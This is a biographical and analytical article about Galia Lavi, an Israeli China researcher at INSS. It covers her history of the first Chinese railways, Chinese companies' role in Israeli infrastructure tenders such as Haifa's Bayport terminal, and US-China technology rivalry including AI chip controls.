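# Galia Lavi: Work and Public Views on China, Israel and Technology

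## Training, posts and co-authors

Galia Lavi is an Israeli historian of China and a policy researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, which is affiliated with Tel Aviv University. Most of her published work is about Chinese activity in Israel and the wider Middle East, and what the Israeli government should do about it. Her INSS staff profile lists her current posts as senior researcher, deputy director of the Diane and Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center (the institute's China research group), and head of the project on the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor.

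That corridor, known as IMEC, is a planned trade and infrastructure route between India and Europe through the Middle East. Lavi's other main subjects are Chinese involvement in Israel's infrastructure and the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), China's program, announced in 2013, to build and finance trade routes and infrastructure abroad. These subjects overlap. In September 2026, for instance, Lavi published a paper on lessons for IMEC from the BRI's successes and failures.

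Israel and China have had diplomatic relations only since January 1992. In *Israel-China Relations* (2019), a collection Lavi edited with the center's director, Assaf Orion, the Foreign Ministry official Hagai Shagrir sorts the relationship by decade: first Israeli arms sales, then agriculture, then trade and technology. The arms sales ended badly. The Clinton administration opposed a large sale of early-warning aircraft to China, and Israel had to cancel it in 2000. In 2005 a second crisis, over attack drones Israel had sold to China earlier, ended several senior careers in the Israeli Defense Ministry. Trade still kept growing, and in 2017 the two governments declared an "Innovative Comprehensive Partnership". China is thus an important economic partner for Israel and a rival of the United States, Israel's main strategic ally. Nearly all of Lavi's policy writing starts from that situation.

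### A historian of railways

Lavi has a BA and an MA (summa cum laude) in East Asian Studies and a PhD from the Zvi Yavetz School of Historical Studies, all from Tel Aviv University. Her dissertation is titled "From Foreign Tracks to National Rails: The Development of Railways in Late Qing China". In the late Qing period, roughly the 1840s to 1912, China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, and its officials argued over which Western machines to adopt.

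In the Hebrew article *בין שני קווים* ("Between Two Lines"), Lavi compares the first two railways in China. The first opened in 1876 and ran fourteen kilometers from Shanghai to the river town of Wusong. The second dates from 1881 and ran eleven kilometers from Tangshan, a town beside a coal mine, to a nearby village. Neither group of builders asked the imperial court for permission. The government bought the first line and took it apart after about a year of service, but the second became permanent and later grew.

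The first line was built partly through deception. Silt in the river kept large steamships from reaching Shanghai, and foreign merchants wanted a railway around the obstruction. Chinese officials had turned down several railway proposals from the British trading house Jardine, Matheson & Co., so in 1874 the firm set up a company, bought land for what it presented as a horse road, and laid rails on it. The plan became obvious in February 1876, when a small locomotive, the *Pioneer*, appeared. The local Chinese official ordered the work to stop. British diplomats replied that an 1858 treaty allowed them to buy land and build a road on it, and did not rule out a railway. Trains began to run in July. In August one of them killed a local man while the two governments were negotiating over the murder of a British diplomat, and the Chinese side used the accident as a counter-charge. They agreed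 that the Qing government would buy the line for 285,000 taels (a Chinese unit of currency), paid over a year, and that the company would carry passengers, but no freight, until the last payment. After the final run in October 1877, the official Shen Baozhen ordered the line's removal and shipped the parts to Taiwan, where they were never used to build a railway.

Many historians have read this as proof that the dynasty rejected railways, either out of cultural conservatism or because it lacked money and know-how. Others have attributed it to fear of foreign control, and Lavi leans toward this explanation. Shen Baozhen favored other Western technology. Li Hongzhang, one of the most powerful officials of the period, had told a British diplomat in 1865 that any railway on Chinese soil would have to be in Chinese hands. Li later backed the Tangshan line, together with a Chinese businessman,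 Tang Tingshu, and a British engineer, Claude William Kinder.

Lavi links the two cases, which earlier scholars had treated separately. She argues that people, equipment and knowledge passed from the first line to the second, and that this knowledge was decisive for the second line's success. Her evidence comes from memorials to the emperor, official correspondence, the local press and railway company accounts. This is a strong claim to rest on two cases, since the second line also had Chinese promoters and a powerful patron, Li, and the effect of his protection is hard to separate from that of experience. The issue in Shanghai in 1876, though, was who would own and run a line that foreigners had built. Lavi's later work on Israeli ports and railways returns to that problem, with Chinese companies as the foreigners.

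### INSS and the Glazer Center

In December 2018 Lavi was a research associate at the institute, coordinator of the Israel-China program and a doctoral student, according to the contributors' notes to Orion and Lavi's *Israel-China Relations* (2018), the Hebrew original of the collection. Her main interests were Chinese foreign policy and Chinese investment in infrastructure worldwide. The English edition of August 2019 lists the same posts. A later biography, which remains on INSS's *China-Israel relations Archives* page, describes her as a researcher and deputy director of the Glazer Center, and still a doctoral student. The center dates from 2022, so she probably became deputy director before she finished the doctorate. Her current profile lists her as a senior researcher and includes the IMEC project.

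INSS dates from 2006, when it took in an older body, the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. Its stated purposes are to do basic research on Israel's national security and the region's, and to contribute to public debate and government deliberation. It writes for ministers, the defense establishment, academics, the press and the general public. It says it is strictly non-partisan and attributes the opinions in its publications to their authors alone. Lavi's recommendations are therefore hers and her co-authors', not positions of the institute or the Israeli government.

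The institute's interest in China is older than the present center. According to Bar-Ilan University's *יורם עברון* page, the political scientist Yoram Evron founded and ran a China program at INSS, and he was writing about China for the institute between 2007 and 2014. In 2016 INSS set up the Glazer Center's direct predecessor, the Israel-China Program, with money from the Glazer Philanthropies, to build up knowledge of China in Israel and give decision makers researched recommendations. Matan Vilnai, a retired general who had just finished four years as Israel's ambassador in Beijing, joined in January 2017 and headed the program, and Orion took over from him. In 2022 the Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation and INSS turned the program into the Israel-China Policy Center. The center took on professional training and work to raise public and official awareness, and it aims to be a national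 hub for research on the relationship between the two countries.

The same donor helped pay for the 2018 volume and its English edition. Doron Ella, one of Lavi's co-authors, held the title of Glazer research associate.

### The people Lavi writes with

Orion is the most senior of them. According to INSS's profile *Assaf Orion*, he served 32 years in the Israel Defense Forces, including more than two decades in military intelligence and its signals unit, 8200, and then five years (2010-2015) as head of the General Staff's Strategic Division. There he represented the army in negotiations with the Palestinians and led its team in talks with UN peacekeepers and the Lebanese army. He left as a brigadier general and came to INSS in 2015. He has degrees in Arabic and Middle Eastern history from Tel Aviv University and in public administration from Harvard. Little of this concerns China, so in their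 partnership Orion is the strategist and Lavi the China specialist. INSS still listed him as the center's director in November 2026, when he published an analysis of that autumn's meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington.

Lavi wrote *קשרי ישראל-סין* ("Israel-China Ties") (Lavi and Ella, 2018) with Doron Ella, then a doctoral candidate in international relations at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who was studying China's conduct in international organizations. The paper discusses the visit of China's vice president, Wang Qishan, to an innovation conference in Jerusalem in October 2018. No Chinese visitor of his rank had come since 2000. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the visit a sign of growing friendship, but Lavi and Ella were less sure. They granted that economic ties had tightened. Trade had reached about $9.67 billion in 2017, roughly a third of it Israeli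 exports, and Israel had more commercial attachés in China than in any other country. But they offered the trade war between China and the United States as a second explanation for Wang's trip, which came while Washington was also looking harder at Chinese purchases of American technology.

Lavi and Ella thought the Foreign Ministry was right to welcome trade with China and the critics were right to want closer scrutiny of Chinese investment, and their advice drew on both views. Netanyahu was then promoting a body to examine foreign investments, and they made two proposals for it. First, the government should decide which industries are strategic assets, closed to foreign control, and which are open, using the Australian and American lists as models. Second, the new body should consider the whole industry and everything else the investor owns, as well as the individual deal, because Chinese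 companies tend to expand into fields far from their original business. Otherwise, a foreign government could use the companies it owns to build up holdings that give it leverage over Israeli decision makers. I think the second proposal is the more useful one for any regulator, because a regulator that reviews purchases one at a time could approve them all without noticing how much the investor has accumulated.

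Dan Catarivas and Hiddai Segev, who have written with Lavi, contributed to the 2018 volume. Catarivas worked in government for twenty-five years and was Israel's first economic counselor in Beijing before he took charge of foreign trade at the Manufacturers' Association of Israel. Segev was a research assistant in the program and a master's student at the Hebrew University. Lavi's other co-authors include Shira Efron and Yoel Guzansky, whose own work for INSS includes a 2019 memorandum on the stability of the Gulf monarchies.

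### The 2018 volume

*Israel-China Relations: Opportunities and Challenges* came out in Hebrew as the institute's Memorandum 185 in December 2018, and in English as Memorandum 194 eight months later. Orion writes in the preface that Israel's relationship with China was young and growing fast, that Israel knew little about the country, and that the program wanted to supply knowledge officials could use. Its researchers therefore shared the book with diplomats and people from the security establishment.

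The collection has seven chapters. Shagrir describes the mechanisms for cooperation between the two governments, and Catarivas describes the economic relationship and its difficulties. Ella compares how different countries screen foreign investment. Segev and Ofek Riemer trace Chinese arms sales to the Middle East, which had long been minor but were growing for certain systems, especially drones. Oded Eran, a former ambassador, compares Israel's ties with China to its ties with the United States and India. Lavi's own chapter, written with Rotem Nusem, is about Australia, a Western democracy that earns a great deal from China but has also faced national security problems in that relationship. Some of those problems are specific to Australia, which has a large Chinese immigrant community and many students of Chinese origin, but the editors thought others could serve as a warning to Israel.

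The contributors differ in tone. Shagrir writes as an official reporting results, including more than 130 joint studies in basic science. Vilnai is warier in his foreword. He supports economic cooperation but writes that all Chinese companies have ties to their government and that every transaction is a piece of a larger puzzle. He does not establish this sweeping claim in the foreword's two pages.

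Orion's closing chapter contains the main recommendations. He starts from four aims: to gain as much as possible for Israel's economy from China, avoid harming the alliance with the United States, keep Israel's strategic independence, and advance its political goals. He argues that government policy served these aims poorly. It still rested mainly on three cabinet resolutions, the latest from June 2014, whose drafters had overestimated export growth, underestimated tourism and left out risk.

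Orion first wanted Israel to have more professors of modern China and more China experts in its ministries, and to involve them regularly in making policy. Hundreds of undergraduates were studying Chinese at Israeli universities, but the country had fewer than five such professors, and the ministries employed only a few experts. He called for a permanent body across the ministries, perhaps under the director general of the Prime Minister's Office, to set realistic goals and revise them as results came in. Earlier cabinet decisions had outlined such a body, but nobody had carried them out. He also wanted a mechanism to manage the risks of foreign trade and of foreign investment in strategic assets. Finally, he asked the intelligence services and the universities to study China's dealings with Israel's neighbors, with East Asia and Middle East specialists working together.

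The two editions differ on the United States. In the Hebrew edition, Orion recommends quiet talks with Washington to prevent misunderstandings and sudden crises over China. In the later English edition, he calls for talks through many channels and a "Strategic Alliance for Innovation" between Israel and the United States.

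## Chinese companies in Israel's ports, railways and power stations

In *China and National Infrastructure in Israel: Past the Peak* (July 2022), Lavi stresses the difference between a foreign company building a railway and running it. Her clearest example is the Tel Aviv light rail, where Chinese companies have done both.

NTA, the government company in charge of the light rail, issues separate tenders for construction and operations. The state pays a construction contractor for a limited period of work, while an operator gets a long-term contract to manage the line and earns money from running it. Once a tunnel has been handed over, trains can use it even if Israel falls out with the contractor's government, but the line depends on the operator's staff coming to work every day. Lavi therefore sees the risks of dependence and deliberate shutdown mainly in operations, and considers construction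 low-risk as long as the infrastructure is not sensitive. The distinction is less useful for espionage, since a builder can leave communications equipment behind.

The Red Line is 24 kilometers long, half of it underground, and Chinese companies helped dig the tunnels. The Israeli bus company Egged and two Chinese companies, Shenzhen Metro and the China Civil Engineering Construction Corporation, jointly won the contract to run the line. Another contract with a Chinese supplier covers 90 train cars and their maintenance for 16 years. Lavi counts this contract as operations too, which is reasonable because the supplier could stop maintaining the cars. Of the 17 light rail tenders she studied, 13 were for construction and four for operations. Groups with Chinese members won nine of the eleven construction tenders they entered and two of the four operations tenders.

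### Forty-six tenders

These figures are part of a wider count of infrastructure tenders. Israel had no government database of them, so Lavi built one from the websites of government corporations and Chinese companies, parliamentary reports and the press. She found 72 tenders and chose 46, dating from 2001 to June 2022. Each was worth at least 100 million shekels (NIS), concerned national infrastructure and was open to foreign companies. They cover ports, intercity rail, the Tel Aviv light rail and metro, power stations, desalination plants and roads.

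Chinese companies competed in the final stage of 28 of these tenders and won 19, or 68 percent. Thirteen of the wins were for construction and six for operations. French companies, the next most active foreign bidders, took part in 28 percent of the tenders and won 46 percent of those they entered, which works out to six wins in thirteen tenders. American companies took part in 8.7 percent and won 25 percent of those, or one win in four tenders. Four bids are too few to make the American success rate meaningful, but it is notable that American companies bid so rarely over two decades.

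Bidders on large projects form groups that can combine Israeli, French and Chinese companies, so a single tender can count as a win for several countries. Official sources usually name only the winner, so Lavi limited the study to the final stage, which leaves out companies that withdrew earlier. Each tender counts once regardless of its value, so building a bridge has the same weight as running a port for 25 years.

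Lavi is inconsistent about how the six operations wins divide between sectors. Her discussion of each sector implies two for the light rail and one for the ports, but her closing tally lists one for the light rail and two for the ports. The total is the same either way, and her Hebrew version has the same mismatch.

Her yearly counts allow a comparison of the periods before and after January 2020, when the Advisory Board for Evaluating National Security Aspects of Foreign Investments began work. The first and last rows of this table are calculated from the study's data, and Lavi does not report them herself.

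| Period | Tenders entered | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2019 | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| 2020 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| January to June 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 to June 2022 | 9 | 3 | 33% |

Even without the two best years, 2015 (five wins in six bids) and 2019 (four in four), Chinese companies won seven of their nine earlier bids. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the later drop. If the 19 wins were distributed at random among the 28 bids, a drop at least this large would occur about once in eighty tries. But that calculation treats the tenders as unrelated, and several involved the same companies and the same light rail line, so the evidence against chance is weaker than the calculation suggests.

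Nearly all of the drop was in operations. Chinese companies competed in five operations tenders after the start of 2020 and lost them all. The other four tenders were for construction, and they won three: the Rokach bridge, another bridge together with a light rail station, and preliminary works around Rabin Square in Tel Aviv. These were small jobs, but Chinese builders were still winning about as often as before.

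### Rivals, regulators and Washington

Lavi argues that Chinese companies won so many tenders because few other foreign companies wanted the work. The Shanghai International Port Group (SIPG) was the only bidder to run the Bayport terminal in Haifa. In many of the light rail tenders, every competing group had a Chinese member, so the winner was certain to include a Chinese company. Lavi (2024) adds in *Three Years of the Bay Port* that the US ambassador tried and failed to recruit American companies for the port tender.

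This fits the data, but a list of final-stage bidders doesn't show why other companies stayed away. Low Chinese prices may have deterred some of them. European companies often could not match those prices, according to Globes' *Who decides if China will build the Metro?* (December 2025). If so, the lack of rivals was partly a result of Chinese success. Lavi also links the 2015 peak to earlier government contacts. Israel's transport minister signed a cooperation agreement in China in 2012 and Netanyahu visited in 2013, and she thinks these contacts influenced the government's later decisions. That is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that Chinese companies did not necessarily win because Israel favored them.

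She attributes the fall after 2019 to the Advisory Board. Regulators consult the board voluntarily and do not have to follow its advice, so in her view it works mainly as a deterrent. Regulators hesitate to approve a Chinese bid, Chinese companies wonder whether to bid, and possible partners worry that they will lose the contract if they include a Chinese member.

The figures support this better for regulators than for bidders. Chinese companies reached the final stage of four tenders in 2019, four in 2020 and three in 2021, so they were still bidding. But a tender can take years, and some of those bids must predate the board. Lavi points to two later tenders that no Chinese company entered, one to privatize the old Haifa port and one to run the Tel Aviv metro.

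The Soreq 2 desalination plant shows how hard it is to isolate the board's effect. The tender, issued in 2018, was to build the plant and run it for 25 years, and the finalists included Hutchison, from Hong Kong, and IDE, from Israel. In May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited Israel and warned against Chinese involvement in infrastructure. IDE won within days. Energy minister Yuval Steinitz told reporters that IDE's price was lower "by a significant margin". If he was right, Hutchison would have lost with or without a board. Al-Monitor (2020) reported his explanation along with claims that American pressure had influenced the choice. Lavi and Efron (2020), in *Foreign Involvement in Strategic Infrastructures Requires Clear Guidelines*, record both explanations without choosing between them.

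The board may not be the reason a consortium of Chinese and Israeli companies lost the tender for the light rail's Green Line either. The consortium offered the lowest price, but NTA's tender committee judged the bid "manipulative" and disqualified it. According to Globes, the court accepted that the decision was made on professional grounds, although the decision also eased politicians' worries about Washington.

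American pressure had begun by 2018, but it was evidently not enough on its own at first, since Chinese companies won every tender they entered in 2019. Yet Israel created the board amid American warnings, and Lavi writes that the pattern of wins "clearly reflects American influence", so the board and American pressure are not really competing explanations. The Middle East Institute also reports a marked slowdown in new deals after Israel set up the board, but notes that Israeli officials had other ways to refuse deals, as when capital market regulators blocked Chinese-linked purchases of two insurers, Phoenix and Clal.

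The pandemic is another possible cause of the decline. In 2022 Lavi thought it was too early to measure its effect, and in 2025 she named it as a cause alongside the board. Her co-author Orion put more weight on Beijing's role. In the Atlantic Council's *China Israel Relations Transcript* (2022), he says that much of the decline came from China itself and that Chinese investment in Israel peaked in 2018. This explains the decline in investment better than the decline in tenders, since Chinese companies had their perfect year in tenders in 2019, after Beijing had tightened its limits on sending capital abroad.

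Nine bids are too few to separate these causes, but the data suggest that by 2020 Israeli officials had become reluctant to let Chinese companies run infrastructure. The board was probably one result of that reluctance and may also have strengthened it.

### The Bayport terminal in Haifa

The project that worried critics most is SIPG's 25-year contract to operate Haifa's Bayport terminal, which it won in 2015. The terminal opened in September 2021. In *The Launch of the Haifa Bayport Terminal*, Lavi and Orion (2021) describe why Israel wanted the terminal. In 2011, a government committee found that crews at Israel's container ports were 15 to 25 percent less productive than their Mediterranean competitors. The largest container ships could not dock in Israel, so their cargo had to change ships at foreign ports, which cost about $30 million in 2020.

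Opposition grew after a 2018 conference at the University of Haifa. Shaul Chorev, a former deputy commander of the Israeli navy, argued that a country operating a port also controls its communications, and that the United States would become less likely to treat Haifa as a home base. Another retired admiral, Oded Gour-Lavie, accepts in JNS's *Could Chinese involvement in Israeli ports pose a security risk?* that Israel could reduce the threat, but says the government made the decision unprofessionally and that the National Security Council should have more power over such cases.

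Some critics feared a Chinese takeover like those alleged at Hambantota in Sri Lanka and Piraeus in Greece. Lavi and Orion reply that SIPG neither owns the port nor lent Israel any money. Another fear was that SIPG might close the port in an emergency, or threaten to. They answer that the operator is an Israeli-registered company that must follow the instructions of Israel's security authorities in an emergency and could lose the contract if it refused. They add that competition from other terminals also limits its leverage. They admit that replacing a big company from a great power would be difficult. This is the weak point of their argument, because the contract gives Israel little protection if its government is afraid to enforce it.

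Lavi and Orion concede more on espionage. The terminal has no better view of the nearby naval base than many buildings in Haifa, but someone at the waterline could record the sound signatures of ships and submarines. Passing merchant ships could do this too. Critics also feared cyber operations, including against visiting US Navy ships, and suspected the terminal's Chinese-made cranes, which have sensors and communications links. Lavi and Orion answer that the same manufacturer claims 70 percent of the world market and sells to American ports, so Israel should learn from other countries' precautions. Those sales show that many ports share the problem, but they don't make it harmless.

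They consider the damage to relations with the United States the most serious issue. They recommend that the two governments' national security staffs manage this risk together and keep each other informed, out of the media, but they offer no technical solution.

Much of this defense depends on Israeli supervision, which other critics do not trust. Menashri, in *China is a threat to Israel's critical infrastructure*, calls the lack of oversight a systemic failure. Ynet's *How China is acting against Israel* similarly complains that Israel let Beijing tighten its hold on important assets despite repeated American warnings. Lavi and Orion assign parts of the supervision to the Shin Bet security service, the National Cyber Directorate and two ministries, and want the National Security Staff to coordinate them.

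Three years later, Lavi could check some of the predictions. The US Navy kept visiting Haifa, despite the prediction that it would stop. The destroyer USS *O'Kane* came a month after Bayport opened, and others followed. Bayport also kept working through the war after October 2023, despite the prediction that the Chinese would halt it in a crisis, and took ships that could not or would not dock at Ashdod because of rocket fire from Gaza. It handled 830,000 containers in 2023, against about 700,000 at the older Haifa port. Activity at Bayport then dropped by 40 percent, according to its managers, mainly because transshipment collapsed during the war.

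Lavi concludes that events have disproved most of the concerns. That is fair for the concerns about naval visits and for the claim that the port would close in any war. But Beijing had no evident reason to close the port in this war, so the war did not test what SIPG would do under orders from its government. The lack of reported spying also does not show that none took place. Lavi also sees the port's conduct as evidence that Chinese companies act with considerable independence from Beijing. But the same paper quotes a letter in which the chairman of the rival Ashdod port said that China had told its national shipping line, COSCO, not to visit Israel. Lavi points out that he had commercial reasons to attack Bayport, but she does not address his claim about COSCO.

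### What Lavi wanted the government to do

In June 2020 Lavi and Shira Efron pointed out that the board had no basis in legislation and no full-time staff. It could not examine technology investments, which worried Washington most, or investments that did not give the buyer control. They also noted that Israel's electricity rules barred any private company from controlling more than 20 percent of generating capacity, but allowed several companies that answered to the same foreign government to hold more than that together. They wanted oversight to start when officials drafted a tender, so that Israel would not have to reject a bidder late in the process and embarrass itself with both Beijing and Washington.

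That August the State Comptroller published a report on foreign companies in vital infrastructure, and warned that regulators who did not have to consult the board might put economic interests before national security. Lavi and Catarivas (2020), in *Israel Needs a Clear Policy on Foreign Involvement in National Infrastructure*, went further and called for a permanent body with real authority that would publish criteria early in each tender. They wrote that Chinese companies offered low prices and often finished early, but tended to bring their own workers and equipment, so Israeli companies learned little. Foreign contractors had to spend 20 to 35 percent of a deal's value on Israeli products, but Chinese ones did not always reach the required amount, and they mostly bought basic goods such as soil. The paper therefore recommended encouraging partnerships between foreign and Israeli companies,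 and noted that those with European companies had worked better.

In the 2022 study, Lavi calls for a regularly updated government database that would let the board see everything companies from one country are involved in. This builds on her 2018 proposal with Doron Ella to look at all of an investor's holdings. She also wants a limit on foreign involvement in each type of infrastructure, strict enough to prevent excessive control of operations but still leaving construction open to foreign companies. She recommends that the board tell Israeli companies in advance what the state requires of their foreign partners.

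Israel had already tried something similar at the Alon Tavor power station, which a group including a Chinese company bought in 2019. The National Security Council required that the Chinese partner have neither a controlling interest nor a veto. Other operations contracts could include similar conditions, which are less drastic than a ban.

### Past the peak?

In February 2024 the Israel Ports Company disqualified China Harbor Engineering Company from a tender to build a fuel port in Haifa Bay, citing national security. The project was construction, but at a sensitive site, so the decision did not contradict Lavi's distinction. In *Involvement of Chinese companies in Israel’s infrastructure*, a short INSS post, she called the decision prudent and said that companies from other foreign countries should face the same caution. China Harbor went to court and later withdrew its petition. The state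 said the decision applied only to this tender.

China Harbor returned the following year, when it and two other Chinese companies signed contracts with Dalia Energy, a private Israeli producer, to build two power stations with budgets of NIS 3.8 billion and NIS 3.3 billion. Globes' *China still winning major Israeli infrastructure deals* (November 2025) calls such contracts a "back door" around the screening of government tenders. Energy minister Eli Cohen disputed this, saying that every request to build a power station reaches the National Security Council. The council had found no problem with China Harbor at an earlier project, the Kesem power station. The official explanation, which is very close to Lavi's own reasoning, was that the company was doing contract work and would not operate the plant.

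On December 2, 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported that China Harbor and two Chinese partners had signed a deal to build another power station, Reindeer, for about NIS 5 billion. Their client is the Israeli investment company Generation Capital, which will run the station through its energy arm. The energy ministry, when asked whether anyone had vetted the deal, referred the question to the National Security Council, which had not yet answered.

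A count of public tenders would miss both these contracts, which are worth about NIS 12 billion in total, and the work of subcontractors. Lavi told Globes in 2025 that Chinese companies, expecting to lose big tenders, had started working under the winners, for example in the Green Line tunnels. She thinks Israel loses through weaker oversight and higher prices. The Jerusalem light rail supports her point about prices. After American objections to buying cars from the Chinese manufacturer CRRC, the parties agreed that CRRC would supply them from its Australian plant for about 20 percent more.

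Investment is different because the Chinese company puts money in and owns something afterwards. Tomer Fadlon and Roy Ben Tzur, in INSS's *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (May 2026), report that Chinese investment fell from $1.63 billion in 2020 to $343 million in 2022 and about $39 million in 2023. (Their summary gives the last figure in shekels, but dollars fit better with the stated share of 0.12 percent of all foreign investment.) Investment recovered to about $800 million in 2024, but about $700 million of that came from the purchase of one games company. Direct investment by Chinese state-owned companies has almost disappeared since 2023. Fadlon and Ben Tzur, like Lavi, attribute the decline to several causes, including the board, American pressure, the pandemic, the war and Beijing's own caution.

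The description "past the peak" has therefore held up for Chinese ownership and, as far as the evidence goes, for operations, but it now looks wrong, or at least premature, for construction.

The Tel Aviv metro will be a larger test. Lavi said in 2025 that she did not see foreign companies lining up to work in Israel. In October 2026, Globes reported that 19 groups had qualified to compete for about NIS 65 billion of construction work, including companies from China, India, the United States, Greece, South Korea and France. Washington has pressed Israel to keep the Chinese companies out. Globes' *NTA issues PQ tender for autonomous Metro trains* (2026) reports that NTA has also begun to pre-qualify bidders for another NIS 30 billion of contracts, including those for the trains, the signaling and the operation of the system. By Lavi's reasoning, Israel could let Chinese companies dig the tunnels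 but should be much more careful about who runs the trains.

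## Technology, artificial intelligence and the United States

Lavi's distinction between building infrastructure and running it works less well for communications networks. A company can dig a tunnel, hand it over and leave, but a supplier of network equipment usually keeps providing software updates and spare parts for years. Lavi's main paper on technology is about such suppliers.

In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The United States had requested the arrest because it suspected Meng of deceiving banks about Huawei's business in Iran. A month later, in *Control of the Global Technology Market*, Segev and Lavi (2019) described the arrest as part of a wider struggle between the United States and China over technology, and asked how Israel could keep good relations with both.

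### Who builds the networks

They begin their argument with fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, which they say carry data ten times faster than 4G. Artificial intelligence, internet-connected devices and large-scale data analysis all work much faster on 5G. Whoever controls the networks can influence how information flows, where it is stored and what people use it for. Both powers therefore wanted to set the international standards for 5G, which would also let them set the terms of future access.

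Segev and Lavi count only four companies that could build 5G networks: Huawei and ZTE from China, and Ericsson and Nokia from Europe. Samsung, from South Korea, was just entering the market. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Stuck in the Middle*, which compares 5G policy in Germany and Israel, counts roughly five suppliers. The United States had no supplier of its own and depended on the European companies. Segev and Lavi suggest that the US government may have thought its chipmakers, Qualcomm and Intel, gave it enough control.

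If so, their own account of ZTE shows that the assumption was not foolish. ZTE had broken American sanctions by trading with Iran and North Korea. In 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling it components for seven years, and made it pay penalties, dismiss senior executives and accept American supervision. The ban hurt ZTE badly because it depended on American parts. This shows that a company can build networks around the world and still rely on another country's chips. Segev and Lavi don't draw that conclusion, but this kind of dependence has turned out to matter a great deal for AI.

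Their last premise is that Washington was pressing its allies to choose a side, with some success. Australia barred 5G suppliers that might have to obey a foreign government. New Zealand's intelligence agency blocked a local company from using Huawei parts, and British Telecom planned to remove Huawei components from its existing networks within two years. Japan and India announced that they would exclude the Chinese companies. But Germany opposed any boycott, a French minister said Huawei was welcome, and Canada had not yet acted against the company itself.

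### Chinese equipment in Israel, Israeli technology in China

A data security authority inside the Shin Bet already barred Chinese companies from building telephone networks in Israel, and Israeli phone companies avoided Chinese parts. Segev and Lavi call this an unofficial policy and say it is unclear how far it was enforced.

They also found that Israel had no official policy on Chinese communications components inside strategic sites such as ports and railways. The tender for Haifa's new port, which SIPG won, required the operator to set up the communications systems in its own area. In February 2018 a Chinese group won a contract for the Tel Aviv light rail's tracks, electricity and communications. In principle, a Chinese company that could not sell a switch to an Israeli phone company might therefore install one in a port.

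Chinese consumer products faced even fewer obstacles. Chinese brands had about 18 percent of the Israeli mobile phone market at the end of 2018, and one of them, Meizu, was among the winners of a 2016 tender to supply phones to ministry employees. Segev and Lavi also worry about electric scooters that track their riders' location, cheap drones that can photograph sensitive areas, and street cameras in "smart city" systems. They warn that China could use such devices to collect data or sabotage operations.

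Yet they think selling Israeli technology to China could be the greater danger. They worry less about what China would do with the technology than about how the United States would react. Washington might see such sales as helping its main rival in the field where the two were competing. Israel completely blocked transfers of military and dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses) to China, but supervised advanced civilian technology less strictly. That boundary is hard to maintain for AI, since software that recognizes faces in holiday photographs can also help an army or a police force find people.

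Foreign companies can also gain knowledge by hiring people, which export controls on products would do little to prevent. Toga Networks, in the Israeli town of Hod Hasharon, was in effect Huawei's local development center. Segev and Lavi feared that veterans of the Israeli army's technology units would take their military experience to jobs there.

They recommend that Israel do three things:

- hold a continuing dialogue with the United States and other Western countries, mainly through the defense and intelligence services, and take their positions into account in its policy;
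- assess the risks and set up controls at every level of government, both for adopting advanced technologies and for keeping AI and cyber technologies from "unauthorized foreign entities";
- review its relations with China and keep a channel open to explain its position, so that a change of policy does not cause misunderstandings or make Beijing lose face.

Segev and Lavi's advice on AI is thin. They don't specify which entities should count as unauthorized, or which of the many things called AI need protection. They also want Israel's rules on foreign investment to match American demands, which leaves Israel little to negotiate with Beijing. A good channel of communication can make Israel's refusals more polite, but it won't hide them from China.

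### Cases, suspicions and a forecast

Segev and Lavi best support their claims about the sanctions on ZTE, the Western bans, the Israeli tenders and Huawei's ownership of Toga, for which they cite official statements and press reports. They offer much less evidence of spying. British evaluators had found engineering problems in Huawei's equipment and could not say with certainty that its networks were safe, but this did not show that the equipment had been used to spy. For Israel, Segev and Lavi cite no case in which a Chinese phone, camera or scooter, or a Toga employee, passed on secrets.

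Precaution may still be sensible, because a network is expensive to replace and successful spying leaves little public evidence. But a government needs more than suspicion to decide how far its precautions should go. The examples in the paper include a scooter and the core of a national phone network, which plainly don't deserve the same treatment.

The claim about Israeli exports predicts how the United States will behave. Its best precedent is the two arms deals that Washington stopped in the 2000s, which Lavi recalled as "a big issue" in an interview with Schmidt, in *China is Learning in Israel how to do Business in Europe*. Those deals show that the United States will make Israel give up an arms sale to China, but not that it would react the same way to civilian software. Segev and Lavi give no example of a civilian sale that caused a crisis.

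American policy has since moved in the direction they expected, though chips have mattered more than phone networks. The first US controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) lists the gaps in them, including smuggling, stockpiling and legal exports of chips that performed as well as the banned ones. Sobelman writes in *National Technology Plan in Israel* (2024) that Washington was also demanding that its partners restrict China's ability to develop and manufacture advanced chips.

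In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put Israel in the middle of three tiers of access to these chips, with limits on what it could buy. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *The Temptation of Chinese AI*, attribute this partly to American doubts about whether Israel shared US strategic aims and could develop AI responsibly. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The 2019 forecast was partly right, since Washington did restrict an ally over advanced civilian technology, but it did so through a general rule that covered most of the world, not as punishment for a particular Israeli sale.

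Israel's controls have changed less than Segev and Lavi wanted. The investment review they saw being prepared became the Advisory Board, which at first could not examine investments in technology, the area that concerned them most. In the United States, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had the same concern. The center's *Financing "The New Oil"*, which uses investment data from 2010 to 2021, warns that Chinese money in Israel's AI market could put some of the technology at risk.

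Israel has become stricter about Chinese devices, at least in the army. In November 2025 the chief of staff ordered that Chinese-made cars be collected from officers. The security agencies had concluded that the onboard systems of certain models could leak sensitive information or enable spying, according to *IDF orders removal of Chinese cars over espionage fears* (Avni, 2025). The Chinese embassy rejected the allegations, Israel Hayom (2025) reported the next day. The argument is essentially the same as the one about scooters, except that it concerns cars and the drivers have more sensitive roles.

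### Leaks through the Gulf

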